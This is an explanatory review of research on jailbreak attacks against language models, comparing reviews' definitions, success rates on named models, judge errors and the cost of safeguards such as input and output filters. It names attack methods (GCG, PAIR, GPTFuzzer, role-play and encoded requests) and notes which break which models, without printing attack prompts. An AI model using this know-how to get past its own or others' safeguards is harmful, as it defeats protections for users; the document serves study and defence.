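# Jailbreak attacks on language models: what reviews find about success rates, transfer between models and automation

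## What is a jailbreak, and what kinds of review have studied it?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained language model to produce output that its rules forbid. A language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly computing how likely each possible next token (a fragment of text) is and picking one. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models that their developers train to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or bomb-making. Since 2022, researchers and hobbyists have been publishing inputs that get the forbidden answers anyway. There is now enough literature on jailbreaks for reviews of it to exist, but reviewers do not all define "jailbreak" the same way.

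### How a model learns to refuse

After training on a very large body of text, a language model will continue a harmful passage about as readily as a harmless one. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, describe two stages at which developers try to prevent this. Before the main training run, developers filter harmful material out of the data. Afterwards, they train the model further on curated example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes the kinds of answers people prefer more likely.

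Safety training makes refusal the likely continuation of requests that resemble those in the safety data, but it doesn't give the model a rule to look up before it answers. A request with the same meaning in a different form may therefore not be refused. Further training can also weaken the tendency to refuse. Peng and colleagues cite work by Qi and others in which fine-tuning on harmless data compromised a model's safety.

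### What counts as a jailbreak

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines a jailbreak formally. An attacker starts with a harmful request H that the safety-trained model M would normally refuse. The attacker applies a transformation T and sends T(H) to the model, which returns a response R = M(T(H)). The jailbreak succeeds if a judge, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another model, looks at both H and R and decides that R fulfils the harmful intent of H.

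The judge gets the original request because the rewritten prompt may no longer show the intent. However, the same paper's formula for the attack success rate, a few pages later, uses the rewritten prompt as the judge's input. This is probably a slip, but the choice can change results. In *SoK* (both papers' titles begin with this abbreviation of "systematization of knowledge"), Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave identical outputs to a widely used automated judge and found that its verdict could change with the accompanying description of the harmful behaviour.

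The definition also requires that the model "would normally refuse" the request. Models answer some harmful requests without any attack, and under this definition such an answer is a failure of safety training but not a jailbreak.

*From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (Mao, Cui and colleagues, 2025) defines a jailbreak as an optimization problem in which the attacker fixes a target output and looks for the input that makes it most probable. This definition suits attacks that search by computation, but it is narrower than what most people care about, since a harmful question usually has many harmful answers. The paper also uses the term much more broadly for agents, meaning models that act through tools, where a jailbreak can produce an action that isn't forbidden. In its example, a user asks a shopping agent for 20 apples and an attacker tricks the agent into adding 10 bananas.

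Geng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, distinguish jailbreaks, which get past safety training to obtain harmful content, from prompt injections, which change the task the model carries out, typically through text the attacker has planted in a web page or document. The distinction is sound, but authors often use the two terms interchangeably, according to *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a systematic review of threats to systems built on language models. Peng and colleagues, for example, list prompt injection as one way of jailbreaking. A review's figure for "attacks" may therefore cover both.

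### What the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and can read its internal values as it runs. The attacker can use these to calculate which small changes to an input would make a given output more likely. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, but can learn from refusals and try again. Hong and colleagues add a gray-box level, where the attacker gets partial signals, such as the probabilities that some services report for each token.

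Whether someone has white-box or black-box access depends on how they use the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it, but someone who uses the same model through a company's interface has black-box access. Xu and colleagues list DeepSeek-V3 as available both ways, and Hong and colleagues tested it as a black box.

Of the 34 attacks that Xu and colleagues tabulate, 25 require only queries to the model (black-box access), six require full white-box access, and three combine queries with a surrogate model. The survey *Safeguarding large language models* also describes black-box attacks as more common. In a surrogate attack, the attacker works on a model that is open to inspection (the source model) and then tries the result on a different one (the target model). The attack transfers if it also works on the target. Transfer matters most for closed commercial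 models, whose weights outsiders cannot inspect.

White-box access also allows attacks that are not jailbreaks if a jailbreak is defined as an input. Hong and colleagues include malicious fine-tuning and direct editing of weights in their classification of attacks. Xu and colleagues exclude fine-tuning and pre-filling, where the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer. These exclusions make the measurement cleaner, since retraining a model until it stops refusing removes the safeguard and so tells us little about how well that safeguard resists prompts.

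### Where a safeguard can sit

Developers can put protection at five places along the path of a request, and Xu and colleagues sort 20 published defences accordingly.

- The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator places ahead of the user's text, can include safety instructions. One of the 20 defences works this way.
- An input filter screens the request before the model processes it, with a classifier or hand-written rules (four defences).
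- Model training builds the resistance into the weights (seven defences, the largest group). Each model needs its own round of it.
- Monitoring during generation reads the model's internal values, or steers its choice of tokens, while the answer is forming (four defences).
- An output filter checks the finished answer and blocks or rewrites it (four defences).

What a safeguard can catch depends on where it is placed. Hong and colleagues note that external filters can protect a hosted model without changing its weights, but may miss concealed intent, block harmless requests or slow the service down. An output filter can check what the model actually produced, but that check comes too late if the model is an agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file.

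Defenses with the same name can be applied at different stages. Xu and colleagues list the perplexity filter, which flags text that a language model rates as improbable, among the input filters, but the version that Hong and colleagues ran under that name scores the model's own candidate answers. Two reviews that report on "the perplexity filter" may therefore have tested different things.

In these experiments, "undefended" means that the researchers added no defenses of their own. Xu and colleagues report that o1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have guardrails on the developer's side, so even in the undefended condition, attacks on those models face guardrails as well as safety training.

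### What "across architectures" means

A model's architecture is the kinds of layer in its network and how they connect. Nearly all current language models share one architecture, the transformer. Researchers who write that a jailbreak works across architectures nearly always mean only that it works across model families such as Llama, Qwen and GPT.

Those families differ in size, how they split text into tokens, training data, safety training and how the developer serves them. The differences in safety training alone are large. For Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, Xu and colleagues list only a system prompt. For Llama 3 8B, they list guardrails, cleaned training data, supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. If an attack succeeds on Mistral and fails on Llama, the network's design is one of the less likely reasons.

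Among transformers, Mao and colleagues single out mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-R1, which route each token through a few of many sub-networks and share the attention layers. Both SoKs tested one such model, DeepSeek-V3, but neither compared it with an otherwise similar model without the routing, so their results cannot show whether the routing itself affects jailbreaks.

As far as developers have disclosed their designs, neither team tested a model that wasn't a transformer, so the evidence on transfer in these reviews is about transformers. For several closed models, even the size is secret. The closest thing to such a test is a primary study, *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026), whose references include a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model alongside Llama and Mistral. Mamba is a state-space model, which carries forward a compressed running summary of the text instead of using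 attention to look back over it. But the study is about detecting jailbreaks from a model's internal representations, not about whether attacks transfer between models.

### Kinds of review

Medicine has the most settled vocabulary for reviews, and writers on AI security borrow it rather loosely. A systematic review asks a fairly narrow question, fixes its search and inclusion rules in advance, grades the quality of the studies it finds and, where they are similar enough, pools their results into one estimate. A scoping review maps a field, and Munn, Peters and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic review or scoping review?*, recommend it for finding gaps, clarifying concepts or examining how researchers in an area work. The methods paper *Scoping reviews* explains that scoping reviewers can usually skip the grading because they want an overview of what exists, not a synthesis of the results.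 In a narrative survey, authors choose and arrange the literature by their own judgment. An SoK is a genre from computer security in which authors classify a body of work and, in the jailbreak literature, often rerun parts of it.

Geng and colleagues come closest to the systematic model. They searched nine databases on 4 August 2025, found 586 distinct studies, removed 478, and added 20 by following citations, which left 128. Two authors then independently applied a quality checklist. Readers can retrace all of these steps, which most reviews in the field don't allow. The selection was less strict than it sounds, though. The abstract calls the 128 studies peer-reviewed, but the inclusion rules admit "high-quality arXiv preprints". The checklist seems to have excluded nothing, since there were 128 studies both before and after this step. And although the review separates prompt injection from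 jailbreaking, its inclusion rule uses an older definition that covers both (any attack that manipulates a model through maliciously constructed prompts). The review can establish which attacks and defences researchers have proposed, but it is a weak basis for saying how often jailbreaks in particular succeed.

The narrative surveys are useful for getting an overview of the field and for tracing a claim to its origin. Mao and colleagues cover both text models and agents. Peng and colleagues have updated their survey to include work up to 2026, and they describe a search across four databases, but they selected papers partly on "citation impact", which favours older and more striking work. Hakim, Gharami and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs*, a survey from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC), cover 2022 to 2025 and give success rates as ranges, such as 90 to 99% for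 advanced automated attacks on open-weight models. These ranges combine figures from papers that used different models, requests and judges, so they summarise reported results and do not estimate the success rate one should expect. *Against The Achilles’ Heel*, a survey of 129 papers on red teaming (attacking a system to find its faults), has the same limits.

Only the SoKs can compare attacks under matched conditions. Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks and five defences on ten models. Hong and colleagues ran 20 attacks and nine defences on 11 models, using the same 100 harmful requests. After they excluded incompatible pairings, this gave 1,662 combinations of model, attack and defence. A third, *SoK* (2025), concentrates on guardrails and, by Hong and colleagues' count, covers three models, nine attacks and nine defences. Controlling the conditions narrows the scope. Hong and colleagues tested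 only single-turn attacks, in which the attacker does not build up a conversation with the target, so their results don't cover the multi-turn attacks in their own classification. They also left out methods that need a specially fine-tuned assistant model.

No published scoping review appears to focus only on jailbreaks. *Large Language Models in Cybersecurity* (Jangirala, Gupta and Mandal, 2026) draws on 153 studies and follows PRISMA-ScR, the standard reporting checklist for scoping reviews, but it also covers phishing, malware and threat detection. It can show where jailbreaks fit among the security uses and risks of language models. Its literature ends in December 2024, so it does not cover later attacks or models.

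*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (Chang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies of how medical language models handle difficult inputs. Two physicians selected the studies from 5,331 records. Adversarial prompts, a category that includes prompt injections and induced errors as well as jailbreaks, appear in 39% of the studies. Only 11 of the 33 used tests resembling an exchange that could plausibly occur in a clinic. Chang, Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that they neither pooled results nor graded the studies, so their review is evidence of how people test these models but should not be used as a source for a violation rate (the share of harmful requests that end in forbidden output).

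| Review | Date | Kind | Studies covered | Literature up to | Own experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | May 2026 | SoK | 34 attacks and 20 defences tabulated; 28 earlier works compared | No date given; newest attacks listed are from 2025 | Yes: 13 attacks, 5 defences, 10 models |
| Hong and colleagues | 2025, since revised | SoK | 272 | May 2026 | Yes: 20 attacks, 9 defences, 11 models |
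| Hakim and colleagues (UMBC) | January 2026 | Narrative survey | No count in the abstract | 2025 | No |
| Peng and colleagues | 2024, since revised | Narrative survey with a described search | No count given with the search | 2026 | No |
| Mao and colleagues | 2025 | Narrative survey | No count in the introduction | No date in the introduction | No |
| Geng and colleagues | 2026 | Systematic review (prompt injection) | 128 | 4 August 2025 | No |
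| Jangirala and colleagues | July 2026 | Scoping review (cybersecurity) | 153 | December 2024 | No |
| Chang and colleagues | May 2026 | Scoping review (medicine) | 33 | 23 September 2025 | No |

The reviews draw on many of the same papers, so adding up their study counts would overstate the evidence. Two automated attacks from 2023, GCG and PAIR, appear in Peng and colleagues' survey and in both of the larger SoKs. When several reviews agree that an attack is effective, they may all be repeating its inventors' first results. The shared evidence on transfer between models is also thin. Xu and colleagues compared their own work with 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys, and credited only three with covering transfer.

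## What is a violation rate, and why do reviews report such different ones?

Hakim and colleagues report rates of 90 to 99% for automated attacks on open-weight models and 80 to 94% for black-box attacks on proprietary ones. Hong and colleagues ran 16 black-box attacks on six hosted models, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, and got an average of 26.5%.

Both reviews can be right. Hakim and colleagues quote high results reported by attack developers, who want to show what their attacks can do, while Hong and colleagues average strong and weak attacks together. This difference explains most of the gap. The rest comes from the age of the models, the choice of harmful requests, the number of tries and the judge.

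### The three rates

The violation rate is the share of tested harmful requests that end in forbidden output. Papers usually call it the attack success rate, or ASR. Suppose a researcher tests N requests. For each request s, let Y(s) be 1 if the judge counts the model's output as a violation and 0 if it does not. Then:

violation rate = (Y(s₁) + Y(s₂) + … + Y(s_N)) / N

The clean rate and the undefended rate are this same average under two conditions. For the clean rate, the researcher sends each request plainly, with no attack. For the undefended rate, the researcher applies an attack to each request and adds no safeguard to those the model already has. (With a further safeguard in place, the result is a defended rate, which the next section covers.)

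The undefended rate minus the clean rate shows what the attack contributed overall. Hong and colleagues also split this difference into two parts by following each request separately:

undefended rate − clean rate = (share of requests that went from safe to harmful) − (share that went from harmful to safe)

For gpt-4.1, the clean rate was 12.0% and the average undefended rate was 38.9%, a rise of 26.9 points. The attacks changed the response from safe to harmful on 31.7% of requests and from harmful to safe on 4.8%. Changes from harmful to safe are common with small models, and they make some of those models look safer than they are.

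These rates come from fairly small samples. With 100 requests and a measured rate of 50%, the usual 95% margin of error is about 10 points either way. A measured rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Both figures hold only if the requests were drawn at random from a larger set, which they rarely are.

### Two large experiments

Hong and colleagues attacked 11 models. Six were hosted models that they could only query. The other five were small open-weight models that they ran themselves, so they could also try four attacks that need white-box access. They set the temperature (how randomly a model chooses tokens) to zero where they could, and cut answers off at 512 tokens. Another model, gpt-4.1-mini, then marked each answer as harmful or not without seeing the request.

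| Model | Clean rate | Average over 16 black-box attacks | Strongest single attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2 | 0.0% | 4.7% | 41.8% |
| gemini-3-flash | 3.0% | 9.2% | 36.0% |
| claude-sonnet-4 | 1.0% | 11.0% | 68.0% |
| gpt-4.1 | 12.0% | 38.9% | 94.0% |
| doubao-seed-1.6-flash | 26.0% | 46.1% | 86.0% |
| deepseek-v3 | 20.0% | 49.2% | 91.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.2% | 24.8% | 81.1% |
| Phi-4-instruct | 18.0% | 29.5% | 81.0% |
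| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.0% | 39.4% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0% | 44.0% | 97.0% |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 52.0% | 46.4% | 96.0% |

For the last five models, the strongest attack may be one of the four white-box ones.

Xu and colleagues tested 13 attacks on ten models with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a widely used set published in early 2024. They kept each attack's original settings and allowed conversational attacks up to 20 turns. Two automated judges scored the answers, and people settled the cases where the judges disagreed.

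The lowest average was 16.8% for o1-mini, followed by 23.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 23.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 35.1% for Qwen2.5-Max and 41.6% for Llama 3 8B. The other five models, including GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3, averaged between 56% and 62%. The paper's text gives about 17% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the 13 results in its table average 23.2%. The table has no row for the plain requests, so there is no baseline to subtract, and some of these violations may be answers that the model would have given anyway.

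Individual results in both papers are less precise than they look. For some pairs of attack and model, Xu and colleagues report two different rates from what looks like the same test. One attack on Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a rate of 26.5% in one table and 5.0% in another. Hong and colleagues measured a rate of 90% for the GPTFuzzer attack on Llama-3.1-8B in their main run, then 100% in each of three repeat runs on the same requests. Averages over many attacks should vary less.

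### The best attack or the average attack

When only the strongest attack on each model is counted, Hong and colleagues' average for the six hosted models rises from 26.5% to 69.5%. The strongest attack scores between 86 and 94% on gpt-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao, which is within the range Hakim and colleagues give for proprietary models. The strongest attacks on the five open-weight models average 90.6%, also within the survey's range for such models. Despite its low headline figure, Hong and colleagues' experiment therefore roughly reproduces the survey's high figures, except on the three most resistant hosted models.

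DeepSeek-V3 is a good test of this explanation because three teams attacked it independently. The third study, *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), tested 17 attacks on nine models using 160 forbidden questions.

| Team | Average attack on DeepSeek-V3 | Strongest attack on DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 49.2% | 91.0% |
| Xu and colleagues | 61.6% | 99.0% |
| Chu and colleagues | 75% | 100% |

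The averages differ by 26 points and the maxima by nine. An average depends on which attacks the team included, and a few old or badly matched ones will pull it down, whereas the maximum depends only on whether at least one of them works.

The maximum is the better measure of whether a determined attacker can break a model, since an attacker is free to drop the methods that fail. The average is closer to what someone would get by picking a published attack at random, which isn't a very realistic threat. It is still useful for comparing models, because a low average means that most known attacks have stopped working.

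The average success rate on gpt-5.2 was 4.7%, while the maximum was 41.8%, from GPTFuzzer. The other 15 attacks averaged about 2%, so the overall average describes them fairly well but greatly understates GPTFuzzer's success. The maximum has a weakness too, because researchers pick it after seeing the results. An attacker who doesn't know in advance which method works on gpt-5.2 has to spend time finding out.

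### Newer models

Hakim and colleagues include sources from as far back as 2022, so many of those sources tested models that developers have since replaced. Some developers' newer models have much lower violation rates. In Hong and colleagues' experiment, the clean rate fell from 12% for gpt-4.1 to zero for gpt-5.2, the average undefended rate from 38.9% to 4.7%, and the rate under the strongest attack from 94% to 41.8%.

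Xu and colleagues describe the same trend as "a qualitative leap". Two attacks that succeeded more than 90% of the time on GPT-3.5 succeeded 9% of the time or less on o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But another attack, ReNeLLM, reached 68.5% on o1-mini and 79.5% on Claude. Newer models also differ by developer, which is a better guide to the violation rate than release date is. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B are also newer, but they averaged about 62%, no better than GPT-3.5.

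Newer models may have lower violation rates because they saw requests from HarmBench, which has been public since early 2024, in training. Xu and colleagues tested this by training two older models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on HarmBench. The models' average violation rate fell from 60% to 32.1%, still above the 19.8% average of the two most resistant newer models, o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Xu and colleagues conclude that recent gains come mainly from better safety training and not from leaked test questions.

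Their numbers support a weaker conclusion. Training on HarmBench closed 28 points of the 40-point gap between the older and newer models, so exposure to the benchmark could in principle explain most of the difference. But the retrained models improved nearly as much (by 26 points) on a fresh set of requests that overlapped little with HarmBench, which is evidence against simple memorisation. Training on a benchmark's requests seems to work as ordinary safety training. If the newer models did see HarmBench, part of their improvement may come from that exposure and still carry over to other requests.

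### The choice of requests

A violation rate depends on what the researchers ask the model to do. A model that never explains how to build a weapon may still write a misleading advertisement, and most test sets contain both kinds of request, in proportions chosen by their designers.

Hong and colleagues chose their requests to make the test informative. In a trial run, they put 300 requests from three existing benchmarks plainly to 29 models and scored the answers with seven judge configurations. They kept only the 50 requests that models answered most often and the 50 that models answered least often. The first group tests safeguards, since models tend to comply with these requests. The second leaves more room for an attack to make a difference. Even in the second group, judges counted 46.4% of the trial answers as violations, compared with 89.3% in the first.

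The rates are therefore for comparing models and attacks on the same material, not for estimating everyday risk. The 100 requests are not a sample of what people really ask, so an average of 26.5% does not mean that about a quarter of malicious users get what they want.

The clean rate can also vary widely when the requests stay the same. The 100 chosen requests gave an average clean rate of about 68% in the trial run, but 22% over the 11 models in the main experiment, where rates ranged from 0 to 55.2%. The main experiment used different models and a different judge, and one of the judge configurations in the trial counts nearly anything that isn't a refusal as a violation. Hong and colleagues don't separate the effect of changing the models from the effect of changing the judge.

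Chu and colleagues built their own set of questions, ten for each of 16 categories drawn from five companies' usage policies. Llama 3 8B answered 39% of them with no attack, which is a high clean rate for a model that resists many attacks. Usage policies forbid many things that safety training may not cover. Reviewers who quote a success rate from this study without the clean rate will credit attacks with answers the model gives without them.

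When Xu and colleagues repeated their attacks on the fresh set of requests, the average rates for most models changed by less than ten percentage points. DeepSeek-V3's average, for example, fell from 61.6% to 60.6%. But GPTFuzzer's rate on DeepSeek-V3 fell from 88.5% to 12.0%, and another attack's rate on Qwen2.5-Max rose from 0% to 74%. The new requests alone seem unlikely to explain such large changes, so something else in the set-up, or in the hosted models, may have changed between the runs.

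### The number of tries

Many attacks try more than once, and researchers often count a request as broken if any of the tries works. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in n tries is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The term (1 − p)ⁿ is the probability that all n tries fail. With p = 5% and n = 20, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. One paper could therefore report 5% and another 64% as the attack success rate for the same attack on the same model.

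Real tries are not independent, mainly because requests differ in difficulty. In an extreme case with the same 5% average, the attack always works on five requests out of 100 and never works on the other 95, so twenty tries succeed on 5% of requests, the same as one try. Whenever the probability varies between requests, applying the formula to the average p gives too high a result. Repeating an identical prompt at temperature zero also gains almost nothing, because the model will produce nearly the same answer each time.

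Xu and colleagues collected data that bear on this while measuring how consistent each attack is. They used each attack to generate ten prompts for each of 12 questions, and reported how much the results varied. For 88 of the 156 pairs of attack and question, all ten tries ended the same way. This is unsurprising for the attacks that nearly always succeed. But DrAttack, which succeeds only about 26% of the time on average over the ten models, gave ten identical results on nine of the 12 questions. If each try were independent and had a 26% chance of success, ten identical results would occur on about one question in 20.

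Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. In some attacks, a helper model reads each refusal and rewrites the prompt, so later tries may be more likely to succeed than earlier ones. Switching to another helper model also helps. Hong and colleagues ran one attack with four helper models writing the prompts, and the success rates ranged from 27 to 61%. At least one of the four versions worked on 88% of the requests. The figure would have been 91% if the versions had failed independently, so whether one version failed on a request was only weakly related to whether another did.

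*AB jailbreaking* (Ahmad, Naseer and colleagues, 2026) reports both ways of counting for one experiment, which tested four variants of each of 920 harmful requests on five open-weight 7-billion-parameter models. The average success rate was 93% when a request counted as a success if any of its variants worked, and 55.7% when each variant was counted separately. If the four tries were independent, the formula would give about 96%, close to the measured 93%.

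A third way to count the same results is to include variants that were never sent to the model. Ahmad and colleagues discarded about a third of their variants before the test, because an automated judge had scored them as weak, and they count these as failures. On Llama 2, the success rate is 54% of all the variants they wrote, 83% of those they sent to the model, and 92% of requests. All three figures correctly describe the same experiment. The underlying counts warrant some caution, however, because for one of the four sets of requests the paper prints exactly the same number of successes for all five models, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

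Reviews rarely hold the attack budget fixed. Chu and colleagues allowed up to 50 modifications of a prompt for each question. For one of their 17 attacks, they generated 50 answers to each question and counted a success if any of them was a violation. For the others, they judged a single answer to each candidate prompt. Hong and colleagues stopped GPTFuzzer after ten queries.

PAIR, an attack in which one model keeps rewriting a prompt in response to the target's answers, averaged about 50% in Xu and colleagues' experiment. In Hong and colleagues' experiment, it averaged 10.0% on hosted models and 27.4% on open-weight ones. However, Hong and colleagues' logs record an average of one call per request for PAIR, so the rewriting it depends on apparently hardly happened. The two experiments also used different models and judges, but the 10% figure probably reflects PAIR's first attempt rather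 than its full strength. The section on automation covers what larger budgets gain in practice.

### Low rates that do not mean safety

Ministral-8B gave harmful answers to 55.2% of the requests when Hong and colleagues put them plainly, but to an average of only 24.8% when they used attacks.

This happens because many attacks disguise the request, for instance by encoding it or presenting it as a programming task. The model has to work out what is meant before it can answer, and an 8-billion-parameter model often can't. In two of the cases that Hong and colleagues describe, Ministral-8B answered the plain request in full but returned an empty response to the disguised one. In another case, a different small model decoded the hidden word wrongly and gave harmless advice about supporting children. A violation rate counts all of these as the model resisting the attack.

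On average, attacks changed the result from harmful to safe for 20.3% of requests on the five open-weight models, but only 4.2% on the six hosted ones. They changed it from safe to harmful about equally often in both groups, for 21.2% of requests on the open-weight models and 20.4% on the hosted ones. Hong and colleagues infer that the groups differ mostly in how they treat plain requests and how well they follow disguised ones, rather than in how often attacks produce new harm.

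If a model already answers half of the harmful requests when asked plainly, an attack can only add violations among the other half. Among the requests that each model handled safely when asked plainly, attacks succeeded on about a quarter for the hosted models and about a third for the open-weight ones. By this measure, the hosted models were somewhat more resistant, even though they understood the disguised requests better. The measure is also closer to the formal definition of a jailbreak, which requires that the model would normally refuse.

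An attack can also backfire when the model understands it. Chu and colleagues tried AIM, a role-play prompt that had circulated widely on the internet, and its violation rate on Llama 3 was zero, although the same model answered 39% of the questions when asked plainly. Llama 3 can follow a role-play, and Chu and colleagues think its developers trained it to reject well-known role-play prompts. So the low rate here reflects a safeguard, but one that may recognise the attack rather than the harm in the request. Readers can distinguish these cases by looking at the clean rate and the attacked answers together, but not from the undefended rate alone.

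### Judges and their errors

Every rate so far depends on a person or program deciding which answers are violations. Researchers nearly always use automated judges because they have tens of thousands of answers to mark. Hakim and colleagues report that agreement for such judges varies between 70 and 93%, depending on the implementation. Jiang, Li and colleagues note in *SceneJailEval* that different evaluation methods often produce inconsistent success rates even for the same requests and models.

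The simplest judge looks for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts any response without one as a violation. That is why the harmless advice about supporting children counted as a violation. The same rule counts a harmful answer as safe if it happens to contain one of the phrases.

Judges that are language models do better. Xu and colleagues tested several on 300 answers that three human experts had labelled, taken from JailbreakBench, another public benchmark. They measured the gap between the violation rate based on each judge's labels and the rate based on the experts' labels.

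- A system in which several models discuss each answer was off by 0.34 points, or about one answer in 300.
- JailJudge and LlamaGuard, two models trained for this kind of work, were off by 8.00 and 8.33 points.
- A general-purpose model that answered a yes-or-no question about safety was off by 11.66 points.

LlamaGuard was 47 times faster than the most accurate judge and used about one-eighteenth of the tokens. Xu and colleagues found that judges tend to make mistakes when an answer contains surface cues, such as opening with "sure", or puts harmful material inside a story.

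These figures understate how often judges are wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If 100 of the 300 answers are harmful, and a judge misses 20 of them and wrongly flags 20 harmless ones, it reports the same 33% rate as the experts despite misjudging 40 answers. For this reason, Xu and colleagues also give an F1 score, which combines the share of flagged answers that are harmful with the share of harmful answers that the judge flags. The discussion system scores 0.99 out of 1 and LlamaGuard 0.90.

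A judge's score on one benchmark may not carry over to another. The judge that Jiang and colleagues built scores 0.995 on JailbreakBench but 0.917 on their own collection, which covers 14 kinds of harm and includes content that is sensitive only in certain regions. Xu and colleagues also took their measurements on JailbreakBench, so their judges may well do worse elsewhere.

Hong and colleagues give the clearest idea of how much a judge can matter, because they had identical outputs judged under different descriptions. They took the saved answers from their attack on Qwen3-8B with four helper models and ran the HarmBench judge on them twice. This judge is a trained classifier that decides whether an answer matches a description of harmful behaviour. The description was the attacker's rewritten prompt in one run and the original plain request in the other. Hong and colleagues' own main judge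 was given only the answer.

| Helper model that wrote the attack prompts | HarmBench judge, given the attack prompt | HarmBench judge, given the plain request | Judge that saw only the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2 | 92.8% | 6.2% | 43.3% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 94.0% | 10.0% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.0% | 3.0% | 27.0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 89.0% | 18.0% | 61.0% |

Each row uses the same answers, and the first two columns of figures also use the same classifier. Changing the description moved the measured rate by 71 to 87 points, more than the difference between the most and least resistant models in either of the large experiments. It also changed the order, with Vicuna-13B ranking as the best helper for the attacker in two of the columns and third best in the other.

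Hong and colleagues suggest a reason for each extreme. A judge that is given the attack prompt may flag a harmless answer because the prompt contains suspicious language. A judge that is given only the original request may miss a harmful answer because the attack turned that request into a different task and the answer no longer matches it. Their own judge avoids both problems, but it can't determine whether a harmful answer is related to what the attacker wanted. They had no human labels for these answers, so they can't say which column is most accurate.

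A judge's errors weaken comparisons between attacks even within a single study. The errors depend on how far an attack moves the prompt from the original request, which varies greatly between attacks, so they can change how the attacks rank. Comparisons between models under the same attack are more reliable because the prompts are more alike.

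## How often do attacks succeed under strict protection settings, and what do those settings cost?

The undefended rates in the previous section come from models with only their existing protection. When Hong and colleagues put a filter on the output of six hosted models, the average violation rate under attack fell from 26.5% to 2.7%, but accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions also fell by 60.6 percentage points, which would make the models close to useless. Other safeguards reduced accuracy much less. One lowered the violation rate on open-weight models to 6.9% with a 4-point loss in accuracy. However, most safeguards do badly against attacks that stretch over a whole conversation.

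### What "strict" means

Many safeguards give each text a score for how suspicious it looks and block it if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also increases over-refusal, the blocking of harmless requests. Under strict protection settings, which some texts call "conservative", the safeguard refuses or blocks uncertain cases.

In the 2025 *SoK* on guardrails, Wang, Ji and colleagues set a perplexity filter's threshold leniently, at the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in JailbreakBench. The filter let through 95.8% of attack attempts. Everything it stopped came from GCG, which adds computed strings that don't read like language. A lower threshold would presumably stop more attacks, but would also block people who paste in code or make many typing errors.

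Reviews make few claims about strict settings. Hong and colleagues describe their input filter as "deliberately conservative". With it in place, attacks succeeded on 9.9% of requests to hosted models and 7.4% of requests to open-weight ones. The filter appears to be the only safeguard in these reviews with that label, so any statement about violation rates under "conservative" settings is based on one filter at one setting.

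Hakim and colleagues come closest to a general claim, reporting that attacks using feedback from the model "often retain residual success above 15%" against layered protections. Their abstract doesn't name the models, attacks or safeguards behind this figure, so readers can't trace it to an experiment from the abstract alone. Layered protection also isn't necessarily strict, since an operator can stack several lenient filters.

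In the main experiments of the two larger SoKs, Hong and colleagues and Xu and colleagues ran each safeguard at a single setting, so the results don't show what happens as one safeguard becomes stricter. They compare different safeguards, some better made than others, so a high cost may reflect a crude design more than strictness.

### Measuring a safeguard

The defended rate is the violation rate under attack once a further safeguard is in place. Two measures compare it with the undefended rate:

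defence gain = undefended rate − defended rate

defence success rate = (undefended rate − defended rate) / undefended rate

Hong and colleagues report a safeguard's gain, meaning how many percentage points it takes off the attack success rate. Xu and colleagues report the safeguard's success rate, meaning the proportion by which it reduces successful attacks. For the output filter on hosted models, the gain is 23.8 points and the safeguard's success rate is about 90% (23.8/26.5).

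A safeguard with a high success rate can still let many attacks through, because the rate measures the relative reduction in violations. A safeguard that cuts the violation rate from 80% to 20% and one that cuts it from 8% to 2% both have a success rate of 75%, but the first still lets one attack in five succeed.

Wang and colleagues also measured how many attack attempts each guardrail let through, regardless of how the model responded. Llama Guard, a model trained to classify unsafe text, let through 70.4% of attempts when used as an input filter. Only 22.7% of attempts ended in a violation, because the model itself refused most of those that got through. Without the filter, the violation rate was 23.7%, so the filter lowered it by one percentage point. Someone who saw only the 22.7% figure might credit the filter for refusals that came from the model's safety training.

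*A Systematic Literature Review on LLM Defenses Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreaking* (Correia, Achjian and colleagues, 2026) rightly advises researchers to report how often a safeguard blocks harmless prompts. But it also says they don't need to report what share of harmful prompts the safeguard misses, because that share equals the attack success rate. The two are equal only if the model answers every harmful prompt that the safeguard lets through. Llama Guard missed 70.4% of harmful prompts, but the attack success rate was 22.7%.

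Correia and colleagues reviewed 88 studies and found that many didn't report how much a defence degraded the model's performance. Even studies that used the same model, attack and source of requests had different attack success rates without a defence, because they differed in details such as the temperature. Experiments that test several defences under the same conditions are therefore better evidence of lost performance than a collection of published results.

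### What the filters cost

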